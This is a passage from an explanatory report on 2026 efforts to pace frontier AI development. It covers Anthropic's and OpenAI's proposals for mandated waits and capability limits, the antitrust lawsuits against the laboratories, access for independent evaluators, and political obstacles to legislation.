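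Intelsat's early rules show how a leader can accept some restraint. The American member, Comsat, began with 61% of the votes, so the United States could block any decision, but the most important ones also needed at least 12.5% from other members. A leading AI power might accept such terms in return for its partners' money, chips and political support, and the partners would get a say before they fell too far behind to demand one.

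A joint project would remove the race among its members and make it harder for one country's leader to seize the AI. But a coup inside the project would be more dangerous than one inside any single country, and its members would lose the chance to compare independent attempts. If the countries instead kept separate projects under shared limits, they could still correct each other, but each would have to be sure that the others were obeying those limits.

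### Calls by developers to pace the frontier

In 2026, the leading developers began to ask for shared limits of this kind. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not yet exist. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

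On 12 September, Amodei published a three-step plan. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would manage the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 29 September, laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

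Rivals who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. Within days of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI and citing their public statements as evidence. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company would not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

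In late November, Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of the frontier (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). The government could block models it judged unsafe, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. These limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

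On its own, Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The proposed legal wait is much longer, and the difference makes commercial sense. The best model typically holds first place for about seven weeks, so a company that waited 60 to 90 days while its rivals did not would probably lose its lead. If all the leaders waited equally long, the gaps between them would stay about the same.

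If the leaders delayed each new model by 75 days and developers outside the agreement did not, a developer seven months behind could catch up after about three models. This probably overestimates its progress, since followers learn from what the leaders release and would slow down somewhat too. Amodei's insistence on a legal mandate and export controls is consistent with this concern. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

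Evaluators with inside access could make an agreement easier to trust. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race becomes more dangerous when the teams learn how capable they all are. Evaluators could avoid some of this danger by reporting on a company's precautions without revealing its progress to competitors. They may not yet see enough to do this, because according to thezvi, the companies are giving them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

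David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because large companies can afford the new obligations more easily than small ones. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. These objections have some force even if the developers are sincere. Rules that made the race safer by driving out smaller companies would leave fewer holders of AI and so bring back some of the dangers of monopoly. A government could limit this by applying the strictest rules only to the most powerful models, but small companies can also adapt openly available models in dangerous ways.

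Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the other obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. According to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report, there were no new laws and no real enforcement by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control, but governments had not agreed on one.

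Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the prospects in Congress may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A law of either kind would still need to get past a president who opposes such limits. It would also leave Chinese developers free to continue unless the Chinese government adopted similar limits.
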